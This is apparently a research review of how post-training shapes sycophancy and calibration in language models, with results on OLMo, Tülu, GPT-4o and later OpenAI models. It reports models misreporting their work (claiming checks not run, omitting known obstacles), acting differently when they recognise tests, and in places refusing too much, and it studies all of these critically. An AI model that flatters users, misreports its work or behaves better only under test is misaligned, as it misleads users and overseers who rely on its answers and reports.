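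How much of the score reflects sycophancy is also unclear. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of grade-school math problems about invented people, such as Mr. Johnson, a farmer who weighs his cows. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named individuals and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". The direction may partly capture these features.

Preference training may also have influenced the SFT stage indirectly. Much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had been through preference training, so a model trained on that data could pick up their sycophancy by imitation. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because those models' training methods are not public.

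### How far a claim moves an answer

A model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs its own certainty, so the rate of changed answers mixes the two. Yao and colleagues measured them separately in 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability of each letter. Then they calculated

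gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.

The gap without the suggestion measures how strongly the model favors its original answer, and the push measures how far the suggestion moves the model toward the suggested answer. The model flips when the suggested answer becomes its top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

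Suppose a base model gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 60% and a wrong answer, B, 20%. The gap, which is the natural log of A's probability divided by B's, is ln 3, or 1.10. When the user suggests B, the probabilities become 30% for A and 50% for B. The gap falls to ln 0.6, or −0.51, and the model's preferred answer changes from A to B. The push is the size of that fall, 1.61.

Now suppose that training raises A to 95% and lowers B to 1%, a gap of 4.55. The same push of 1.61 leaves a gap of 2.94, and A is still 19 times as probable as B. The trained model keeps its answer, so counting flips would make it look less sycophantic, even though the user's claim influenced it as much as before.

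In the real models, post-training (everything after pretraining) also multiplied the typical lead of the top answer over the runner-up, by between 2 and 20. The post-trained models therefore changed their top answer less often than their base models did when the prompt contained a claim, even though the claim shifted the lead by at least as much.

The base models' answers also depended on who made a claim. A professor's statement shifted them more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues picked ten such comparisons and ran them across five model lineages and four datasets. The comparisons came out the same way in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining.

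Part of this effect comes from simply mentioning an option, not from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim, even though it endorses nothing. In base models, a claim from the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to this, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. Post-training raised that extra influence to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama 3.1 family. SFT and preference training together can therefore strengthen deference, even if they don't create it.

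### Objections after the model has answered

The results differed when the user objected to an answer the model had already given. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and sorted the questions into five groups by how firmly the model had held its answer. Three of the four base models kept their answers at least 80% of the time in nearly every group. The fourth, OLMo 2, stopped answering with a letter, so it could not be scored. Every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model. The released models gave in more than half the time on their least firm answers, and between 6% and 52% of the time on their firmest.

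SFT was enough to produce this capitulation. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint had the highest capitulation rate, and DPO lowered it. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage.

The models gave way much more often when the user named a wrong answer. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to B on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 abandoned all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would give way less often when it was surer. Qwen2.5 did this, abandoning nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

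This split between prompts and conversations explains part of the older dispute. Perez and colleagues put the user's opinion in the prompt, where base models do defer, while many later studies tested objections. The split explains Gupta and colleagues' result less well. Yao and colleagues say that result matches their flip rates after post-training, but their flip rates for claims in the prompt were lower after post-training. Some of Gupta and colleagues' cues, such as the fake earlier reply, are closer to a conversation, which may account for some of the difference.

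### Why studies of the same OLMo 3 disagree

Yang and colleagues report that DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of dropped answers by 3.3 points, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a rise from 12.5% to 31.6% for the same two checkpoints. Splitting both sets of results by type of question and challenge removes most of the conflict. In the table, the first two rows for each model come from the second paper, and the other two come from Yang and colleagues.

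| Model | Questions and challenge | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Multiple choice, plain objection | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| | Multiple choice, names a wrong option | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| | Mathematics, argues for a wrong answer | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| | Medicine, argues for a wrong answer | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 | Multiple choice, plain objection | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
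| | Multiple choice, names a wrong option | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
| | Mathematics, argues for a wrong answer | 27.6% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| | Medicine, argues for a wrong answer | 79.6% | 69.9% | 71.9% |

The wording of the challenge matters most. The doubling appears only with plain objections such as "Are you sure?", which Yang and colleagues did not use. Their challenges always named a wrong answer, sometimes with a made-up justification or citation. The multiple-choice study also found no rise when the challenge named a wrong option, because OLMo 3's rate was already near 100%.

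Yang and colleagues placed half of their challenges before the question, as in "Note: The answer to the following question is…". In Yao and colleagues' terms, these test deference to a claim in the prompt. Yang and colleagues' score for dropped answers therefore combines two behaviors that training can affect differently.

The two studies also used different questions. The multiple-choice study challenged every model on the same set, which included many simple questions about psychology or marketing. Yang and colleagues challenged each checkpoint only on the questions it had answered correctly, so the set changed from stage to stage. Their overall figure for OLMo 3 also averages a rise in mathematics with a fall in medicine.

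Differences in scoring may add to the gap. The multiple-choice study required a single letter within ten tokens, which left the model no room to reason. It excluded replies without a readable letter, which made up 2% of OLMo 3's replies before DPO and 6% after. Yang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 756 tokens, so a model could rework a calculation before deciding whether the user was right, and used GPT-5.4 mini to grade them. Neither paper varies the scoring alone, so its effect is unknown.

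Tülu 3's sycophancy rate fell with every kind of challenge, including plain objections. On most of these tests, the rate started low enough that it could have risen or fallen. Yao and colleagues found the same fall with their own questions. The choice of test therefore matters much less for this model.

The reason for the fall is less certain. An AI judge chose all of Tülu 3's preference pairs but only about half of OLMo 3's. This difference can't fully explain the fall, because training on OLMo 3's AI-judged pairs alone still raised capitulation. Nobody has published which model wrote each answer in Tülu 3's pairs.

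Yang and colleagues also measured how often a model that was wrong at first accepted a correction. DPO raised this rate from 70.0% to 78.5% in Tülu 3 and lowered it from 76.4% to 71.2% in OLMo 3. Tülu 3 therefore did not simply become more stubborn, since that would have made it resist good corrections along with bad ones. The comparison is rough because each checkpoint got different questions wrong.

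Both models went through a stage called DPO, after which capitulation rose in one and fell in the other. These results can't isolate the effect of DPO itself, because each stage changes the data as well as the method, and a preference stage such as DPO also starts from the model that SFT produced.

### The trouble with testing base models

Because base models only continue text, their scores depend heavily on how researchers prompt them. On the advice test, only 15–48% of their replies were coherent and addressed the user's situation. Yang and colleagues' main results count only those replies, which gives OLMo 3's base model a score of 52.9%, with SFT adding 31 points. If all the base model's replies count, its score is 36.9% and SFT adds 47 points.

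The test that asked models for a verdict on Reddit posts failed because two base models each gave almost the same verdict whatever the post said. SmolLM3's base model excused 0.2% of the writers whom the forum had blamed, and OLMo 3's excused 99.7%.

The high rates at which base models dropped their answers, between 59% and 78%, may have a similar problem. Since these models have no chat format, Yang and colleagues wrote the conversation out as plain text ending with "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that the answer should change. Yao and colleagues instead put base models in the chat format of their finished versions, and found that they rarely gave in to plain objections.

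The wording of the objection probably explains more of the difference than the format does. When the user named a wrong answer, Llama 3.1's base model switched about half the time in Yao and colleagues' test and 59% of the time in Yang and colleagues'. The claim that models don't give in before post-training therefore holds only for plain objections, and even there the evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in to a plain objection about half the time.

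### Confidence before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Yao and colleagues cite it among reports that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes them less so. Comparing a model only at the start and end of post-training can't show whether training on preferences caused the change.

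*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) made the same kind of comparison for three open models and also examined stated confidence. Each model picked the answer it gave the highest probability, then stated how likely that answer was to be right. The table shows the MMLU results for the base and instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
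|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 84.9% → 91.5% | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |

The models were also tested on ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA, for a total of nine comparisons. The ECE of token probabilities rose in all nine, while the ECE of stated confidence fell in six.

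A model's ECE can fall even as its stated confidence rises. On ARC-Easy, Llama's ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085 while its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. Its accuracy stayed at 82.2%, so it went from understating its accuracy by 33 points to overstating it by 8. Across the nine comparisons, average stated confidence was below accuracy in eight for the base models and above it in six for the tuned models. The base models' figures may mean little, since nobody had trained those models to state their confidence.

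Proskurina and colleagues had no checkpoints between the base and tuned versions, but Yao and colleagues' measurements of firmness fill part of that gap. In Tülu 3, the top answer's lead grew during SFT and again during DPO, then stayed the same in the final stage. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage, while accuracy on MMLU barely changed (56% for the base model, then 56%, 58% and 57%). Zhu and colleagues found that PPO did no further damage to calibration after SFT, so these results give more reason than theirs to suspect that the preference stage harms calibration.

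These results don't prove that the training harmed calibration, because a larger lead for the top answer is justified if that answer is more often right, and Yao and colleagues did not calculate expected calibration error (ECE). They do report that the released models typically gave their top answer a probability of at least 89%, well above their accuracy on MMLU. Firmly held answers can hide sycophancy in tests that count how often a model changes its answer. They also make the model resist valid corrections as well as bad advice.

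## Evidence from deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o and released a model so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI changed other parts of the training at the same time, so the case can't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy. Across 14 released models given the same test, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranges from almost zero to nearly half of answers. Information about the user also changes these rates, without further training.

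### The GPT-4o update

In its first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had adjusted the model's default personality and relied too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail.

OpenAI builds such an update with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The April update added new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, as well as a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user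 feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if the total reward still favors correction. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point higher than an agreeing answer, while user ratings score the agreeing answer one point higher. The starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. In the idealized theory at β = 2, training on the primary signal alone lowers agreement to 5%. If user ratings make up 40% of the total reward, corrections still score 0.2 points higher, but agreement falls only to 22%, about four times the rate with the primary signal alone. If ratings make up 60% of the reward, agreement rises to 39%.

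According to OpenAI, the updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives before a conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

### Why the update passed its tests

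OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, had good results, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the new model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because users had responded well, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was the wrong decision.

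The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings. If those ratings favored agreeable answers, the same bias would affect both the training and the test, and exposing it would have required a measure that did not depend on users' approval.

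The AI newsletter Interconnects calls OpenAI's checks fairly extensive and notes that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky when nearly all the measurements look good. Testers' unease is hard to act on because they can rarely say what is wrong. With a score for inappropriate agreement, OpenAI's testers would have had something specific to report.

The favorable A/B test seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful. But the OpenAI users were responding to a whole update, and they may have liked its fresher information or better memory. They also brought their own concerns to ChatGPT and could rate single responses, whereas participants in the experiment consulted a chatbot about a fixed set of decisions.

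### What the GPT-4o case can prove about cause

Restoring the earlier version brought back more balanced responses, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes only that each change "may have played a part". The changes had looked beneficial individually, but the release process had no sycophancy test, so those results are weak evidence about how much each change contributed.

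OpenAI could separate the effects of the three changes (feedback, memory and fresher data) by training eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and giving them all the same sycophancy test. Neither account includes such a comparison. Still, OpenAI's explanation deserves some weight, because the company knows its own training in detail and had little reason to invent a fault in its reward signals.

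The case also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users' votes on their own conversations make models more sycophantic. The case is less informative about self-improvement in the strict sense, because users, not the model, supplied the new signal. The two accounts give no figures for calibration or factual errors.

### Leaderboards as another source of approval

Public leaderboards can create a similar incentive before release. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, and developers advertise their positions. In the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, when two Arena answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, a 59% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 63 points.

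That figure overstates what a developer could gain by making a model more agreeable. The two answers were equally agreeable in about half of the comparisons, and counting each tie as half a win shrinks the lead to about 30 points. The more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways, and many of the users' claims were valid. Still, a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the most votes is using a form of best-of-N selection, which can favor agreement even if nobody intends it.

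In April 2025, Meta promoted the Arena ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked much lower when LMArena tested it. The episode shows that developers can tune a model to appeal to Arena voters, but the difference in rank doesn't show that the experimental version was more sycophantic.

LMArena also publishes rankings that adjust for answer length and formatting. Adjusting for agreement with users would be harder, because users are often right and removing the whole effect of agreement would penalize models for agreeing with them in those cases. The adjustment would first require judging whether each user's claim is correct.

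### Honesty and hallucination in newer models

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch. Behavior now seems to carry more weight in these decisions. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI abandoned the model because it did not meet safety standards.

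OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its headings on safety, hallucinations and alignment do not mention sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it without a separate section. The closest published test simulates long conversations about emotional reliance, in which Astra followed OpenAI's policies more often than Sol did.

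OpenAI tested for factual errors using ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported one. This test could favor a new model even if it were no more accurate. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but on unrelated questions. On the questions the old model got wrong, its error rate is 100% and the new model's is 10%. The size of this bias depends on how many of the reported conversations came from Sol. A random sample of conversations would avoid it.

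Two other tests measured whether the models misreported their own work. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, Sol made them four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not run. In tasks that needed an unavailable search tool, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. Both figures are for the highest reasoning setting. Both behaviors resemble the "deceptive inflation" described in the theory, because a user who can't see the failed step may rate the answer highly.

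These gains are evidence that a more capable assistant doesn't have to be less honest. They don't show what caused the improvement, since OpenAI changed many parts of training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. The cause of GPT-4o's failure is hard to identify for the same reason.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. These caveats concern sensitive requests, so the result can't show whether Astra's expressed doubt about facts became better or worse calibrated.

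The next release did not improve in every respect. OpenAI found that the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this failure under the heading "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its rate of false reports may be higher in ordinary use than in the laboratory.

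*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes developers' complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra was unstable, communicated poorly and hallucinated more, even though it ranked second on a broad capability index. As with GPT-4o, users noticed problems that a headline score did not capture. But first-day impressions can't establish that the error rate rose.

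### Rates across deployed models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from five companies the same 3,298 messages, of the kind they had used in their rubric experiment. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, and older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

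Assistants that have gone through modern post-training can therefore have low rates of sycophancy, so making a model helpful doesn't have to make it sycophantic. But we can't tell from this comparison which step produced the low rates, because developers may have filtered the SFT data, changed the reward or added training against sycophancy, and the starting models also differed. As in the rubric experiment, a model with a low rate might also challenge users too often.

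When the message signaled that the user did not want to hear disagreement, the models inappropriately agreed 34.2% of the time on average, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The models therefore failed most often with the users least likely to question the answer themselves.

Assistants can behave differently in ordinary conversations than in response to messages that researchers write. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2026 analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, based on signs such as unwillingness to push back or praise out of proportion to an idea's merit. It classified 9% of all these conversations as sycophantic, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

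Some Claude models had sycophancy rates close to zero in the Meta test, but this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's classifier assessed whole conversations and counted excessive praise and a lack of frankness, while the Meta grader scored one response to one claim. Spiritual and personal questions also often involve no fact that the model could use to correct the user. A developer could eliminate most of the sycophancy measured by the Meta test and still have much of the kind Anthropic measured.

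### Profiles and earlier conversation

Many assistants store information about their users and add it to later conversations. To measure the effect, Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the models and test messages fixed and changed only the text before each message. Some conditions included a one-paragraph user profile, a 32,000-token conversation, or both. The table gives the average change from the condition with no added text.

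| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching user profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then conversation in keeping with it | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 |

A profile of a different person had little effect on agreement, so the increase did not come simply from having a profile in the prompt. Personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different person. A long technical conversation after the profile weakened the profile's effect, perhaps because the profile was then further from the question.

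All 14 models became more sycophantic with a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile therefore causes the increase, and its size depends on differences between the models. Training could reduce this sensitivity to profiles without changing how a model answers when the profile is empty. A developer who tests only with empty profiles would miss both the sensitivity and any reduction in it.

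The experiment used invented people with profiles that closely matched the questions. Real memories are often sparse or irrelevant, so they may have less effect. This is consistent with OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, although the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

Follow-up messages can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of their answers, and asserting the opposite answer changed 15.5–34%. The size of the loss in accuracy is less clear because the reported figures are inconsistent. On average, 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by 13.3 points, but the paper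 reports a fall of 6.3 points.

### System prompts

OpenAI's emergency fix in April 2025 shows that instructions can reduce sycophancy without retraining. Instructions can also improve honesty. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced how often the new models failed to mention obstacles.

A test of the model alone can give a different result from a test of the product. OpenAI ran its two tests of misreporting on GPT-6 Astra without the standard instructions against deception that its products include. This makes the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol more informative about the models but less informative about what users see. When an assistant's behavior changes overnight, outsiders can't tell whether the company replaced the model or edited its instructions, and OpenAI has done both within two days.

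## How to measure the side effects separately from helpfulness

A win rate doesn't show why a judge preferred a model's answers, so researchers have to measure side effects by testing the trained model's own answers and comparing them with those of a control copy that had similar training without the helpfulness signal. Checking a reward model on a fixed set of answers isn't enough, because training can shift a bias from one trait to another without changing any score on that set. Some common measures of sycophancy and calibration are also misleading, and a model that disagrees with everyone would get the best score on a few of them.

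### Why a rising win rate can hide side effects

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains two new versions of an assistant, A and B. Users make a false claim in one request in ten. The old version lets these claims pass without comment, A endorses them, and B corrects them. If the judge chooses the more agreeable answer 59% of the time on these requests, and both new versions win 60% of comparisons with the old one on the rest, A wins 59.9% of all comparisons and B wins 58.1%. A developer who chooses by win rate would therefore keep A, the sycophantic version.

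A better judge only partly solves the problem. Even if the judge chose A's endorsements only 20% of the time, A would still win 56% of comparisons and look better than the old version. The flaw affects one request in ten, so gains on the other nine outweigh it.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows how fixing one side effect can cause another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on general requests, with a frozen reward model scoring the answers. To discourage long answers, they used

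reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens in the answer ÷ 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four copies at each setting, each with a different random seed, and averaged the results.

| | Before GRPO | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
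| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers dropped after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Ordinary preference training (λ = 0) left confidence, calibration and accuracy close to their starting levels. The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended, but the model also became less accurate and slightly more confident. Most of the rise in ECE came from the lost accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and higher confidence accounts for only 4 of those 19 points. Lowering every confidence rating by the same amount would narrow the gap but would not restore the AUROC, because the ranking of the answers would stay the same.

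Lamparth and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to the loss of hedges, but this is a conjecture because they did not count hedges or test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence. It also doesn't readily explain the lower accuracy on quiz questions answerable in a few words. The reward model may have encouraged errors in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which the same reward model favored invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation that a stronger AI judge marked down.

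The size of the damage is uncertain because, with λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covered only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The side effects can also be different. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which the remaining problem after a similar length penalty was excessive caution, with too many refusals.

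The penalty caused no significant change in sycophancy. The starting rate was 65%, which left plenty of room for an increase, though Lamparth and colleagues suggest it was already too high to rise much. The intervals extend about 6 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest change. It also tested only pushback after an answer, so it can't rule out more flattery or more agreement with false claims.

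### What a fixed set of answers cannot show

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and may conclude that they have removed its length bias if its scores no longer rise with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a removed bias from a displaced one, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on what the starting model tends to write.

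In their proof, every answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, and these are unrelated to one another in the fixed set. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. Compared with training on the original reward, training on the corrected one produces

change in confidence = −β × correlation of length with confidence

change in quality = −β × correlation of length with quality.

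The table adapts the proof to four invented starting models, with β = 1. As before, a larger β means more optimization pressure. The correlations describe each starting model's own answers, and the changes are in standard deviations.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
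| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias displaced, with worse answers |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Useful length removed |

The scores on the fixed set are the same in all four cases because its answers and the two rewards haven't changed. The third row resembles the GRPO experiment. If a model's longer answers are better and more hedged, removing the reward for length makes its answers worse and more confident.

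The theorem shows that fixed-set scores can fail completely, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench predicted the results of optimizing against it fairly well, with correlations of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The proof also requires the fixed set to differ from the starting model's own answers. If researchers sample the set from that model and know β, they can estimate the effect of training by reweighting the answers, though the estimate is unreliable when training favors answers the starting model rarely gives.

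A second theorem shows that researchers can distinguish the four cases using the trained models' answers. They train one model on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measure the average change in true quality and in each unwanted trait. In practice, they need a good measure of quality and can detect displacement only into traits they track. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported all the necessary evidence.

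They also demonstrated the problem in best-of-N selection. A length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 reduced the average correlation between reward and length across the whole set of answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and the average correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one reward model, the accuracy of the answers selected for math problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

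### Setting up the comparison

To isolate the effect of helpfulness training, researchers can start all runs from the same SFT checkpoint and change only the reward. The control runs use the same prompts and number of steps but shuffle the judge's scores among the answers to each prompt. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) includes this kind of control for DPO, randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

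Shuffled rewards don't push the model in a consistent direction, so the control run may stay closer to the starting model than the main runs do. Another run with a neutral judge, like the one in the rubric experiment, can show whether the side effects come from particular criteria or from judging helpfulness in general.

The main runs should cover several strengths of optimization, because a bias can stay small under weak optimization and grow under strong optimization. Lamparth and colleagues also advise testing at least two starting models from different families. The judge that measures helpfulness should be a different model from the training judge and use different criteria. Otherwise, the win rate partly measures how well the model has learned the training judge's preferences.

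These invented results show what such an experiment might find:

| | Starting model | Shuffled reward | Helpfulness, weak | Helpfulness, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against starting model | – | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| Endorses false claims | 20% | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| Endorses true claims | 80% | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| Drops right answers after pushback | 15% | 16% | 16% | 24% |
| Corrects wrong answers after pushback | 50% | 50% | 53% | 59% |

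Under strong optimization, the model endorses false claims 12 percentage points more often than the control does. A team that tested only weak optimization would see a clear gain in helpfulness and almost no extra sycophancy.

Suppose the 33% is the average of four runs that scored 27%, 31%, 35% and 39%. With 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error of a single run is about ±3 points. The runs differ by more than that, and the 95% interval for their average is about ±8 points, or 25% to 41%. The control's 21% is still outside that interval, but the team could have concluded much less from a single run that scored 27%. A team that tracks more traits will also see more of them appear to change by chance.

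### Testing true and false claims

Researchers can ask each factual question in three ways, with the user suggesting the right answer, a wrong answer, or no answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses this design with arithmetic problems. The model was trained on examples in which the user was always right and the model confirmed the user's answer. After training, it confirmed wrong answers too, as expected from the earlier warning about data full of valid claims.

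Counting all agreement as sycophancy would exaggerate the effect in the invented experiment. If the test contains equal numbers of true and false claims, total agreement rises by 11 points between the control and the strong runs, but nearly half of that increase is agreement with users who are right. A grader that checks whether each claim is valid, like the one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, avoids this mistake.

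Testing only false claims creates the opposite problem. Suppose another model endorses 5% of false claims and 40% of true ones. It looks far less sycophantic than the strong runs when tested only on false claims, but it is worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Its endorsement rates differ by 35 points, compared with 57 for the strong runs and 59 for the control.

Real assistants show a similar trade-off. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy separately from failures to give users the validation their situation warrants. A strictly factual system prompt reduced sycophancy in all four models tested but made them fail to give warranted validation in 8% to 42% of cases. A prompt that combined firmness with proportionate warmth cut the sycophancy rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 24.9% without increasing validation failures. Switching from that prompt to the factual one lowered sycophancy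 by another 17.5 points and raised validation failures by 40.9 points.

Questions without a right answer need a different test. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add opposite hints to the same question and calculate

S = log₁₀(share choosing a stance when nudged toward it ÷ share choosing it when nudged away).

A positive score means the model follows the user, and a negative score means it tends to go against the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero on contested yes-or-no questions. A test that counted only agreement might have rated this contrarian tendency as a success.

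The score depends on which stance researchers choose as the reference. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when nudged toward yes and 80% when nudged toward no, its score is 0.05 with "yes" as the reference. The same model answers "no" 10% and 20% of the time, so its score is 0.30 with "no" as the reference. The difference between the two rates is 10 percentage points either way, which makes it easier to compare across questions.

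### Pushback on right and wrong answers

A test of pushback should include questions that the model first answered wrongly, but accepting a correction doesn't always show good judgment. Yang and colleagues had a language model invent convincing support for a wrong answer when the tested model was right, and for the correct answer when the tested model was wrong. This makes the two kinds of pushback comparable. But because the support is fabricated in both cases, a model that yields to everyone would get a perfect score for accepting corrections.

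*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a right answer under unsupported pressure, and how often it fixes a wrong one after reading a passage of relevant evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, DPO training to resist pressure lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers by 32.9 points, but also lowered the rate at which it fixed wrong ones by about 50 points. The same kind of training improved both measures on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, so training a model to resist pressure does not have to make it ignore evidence.

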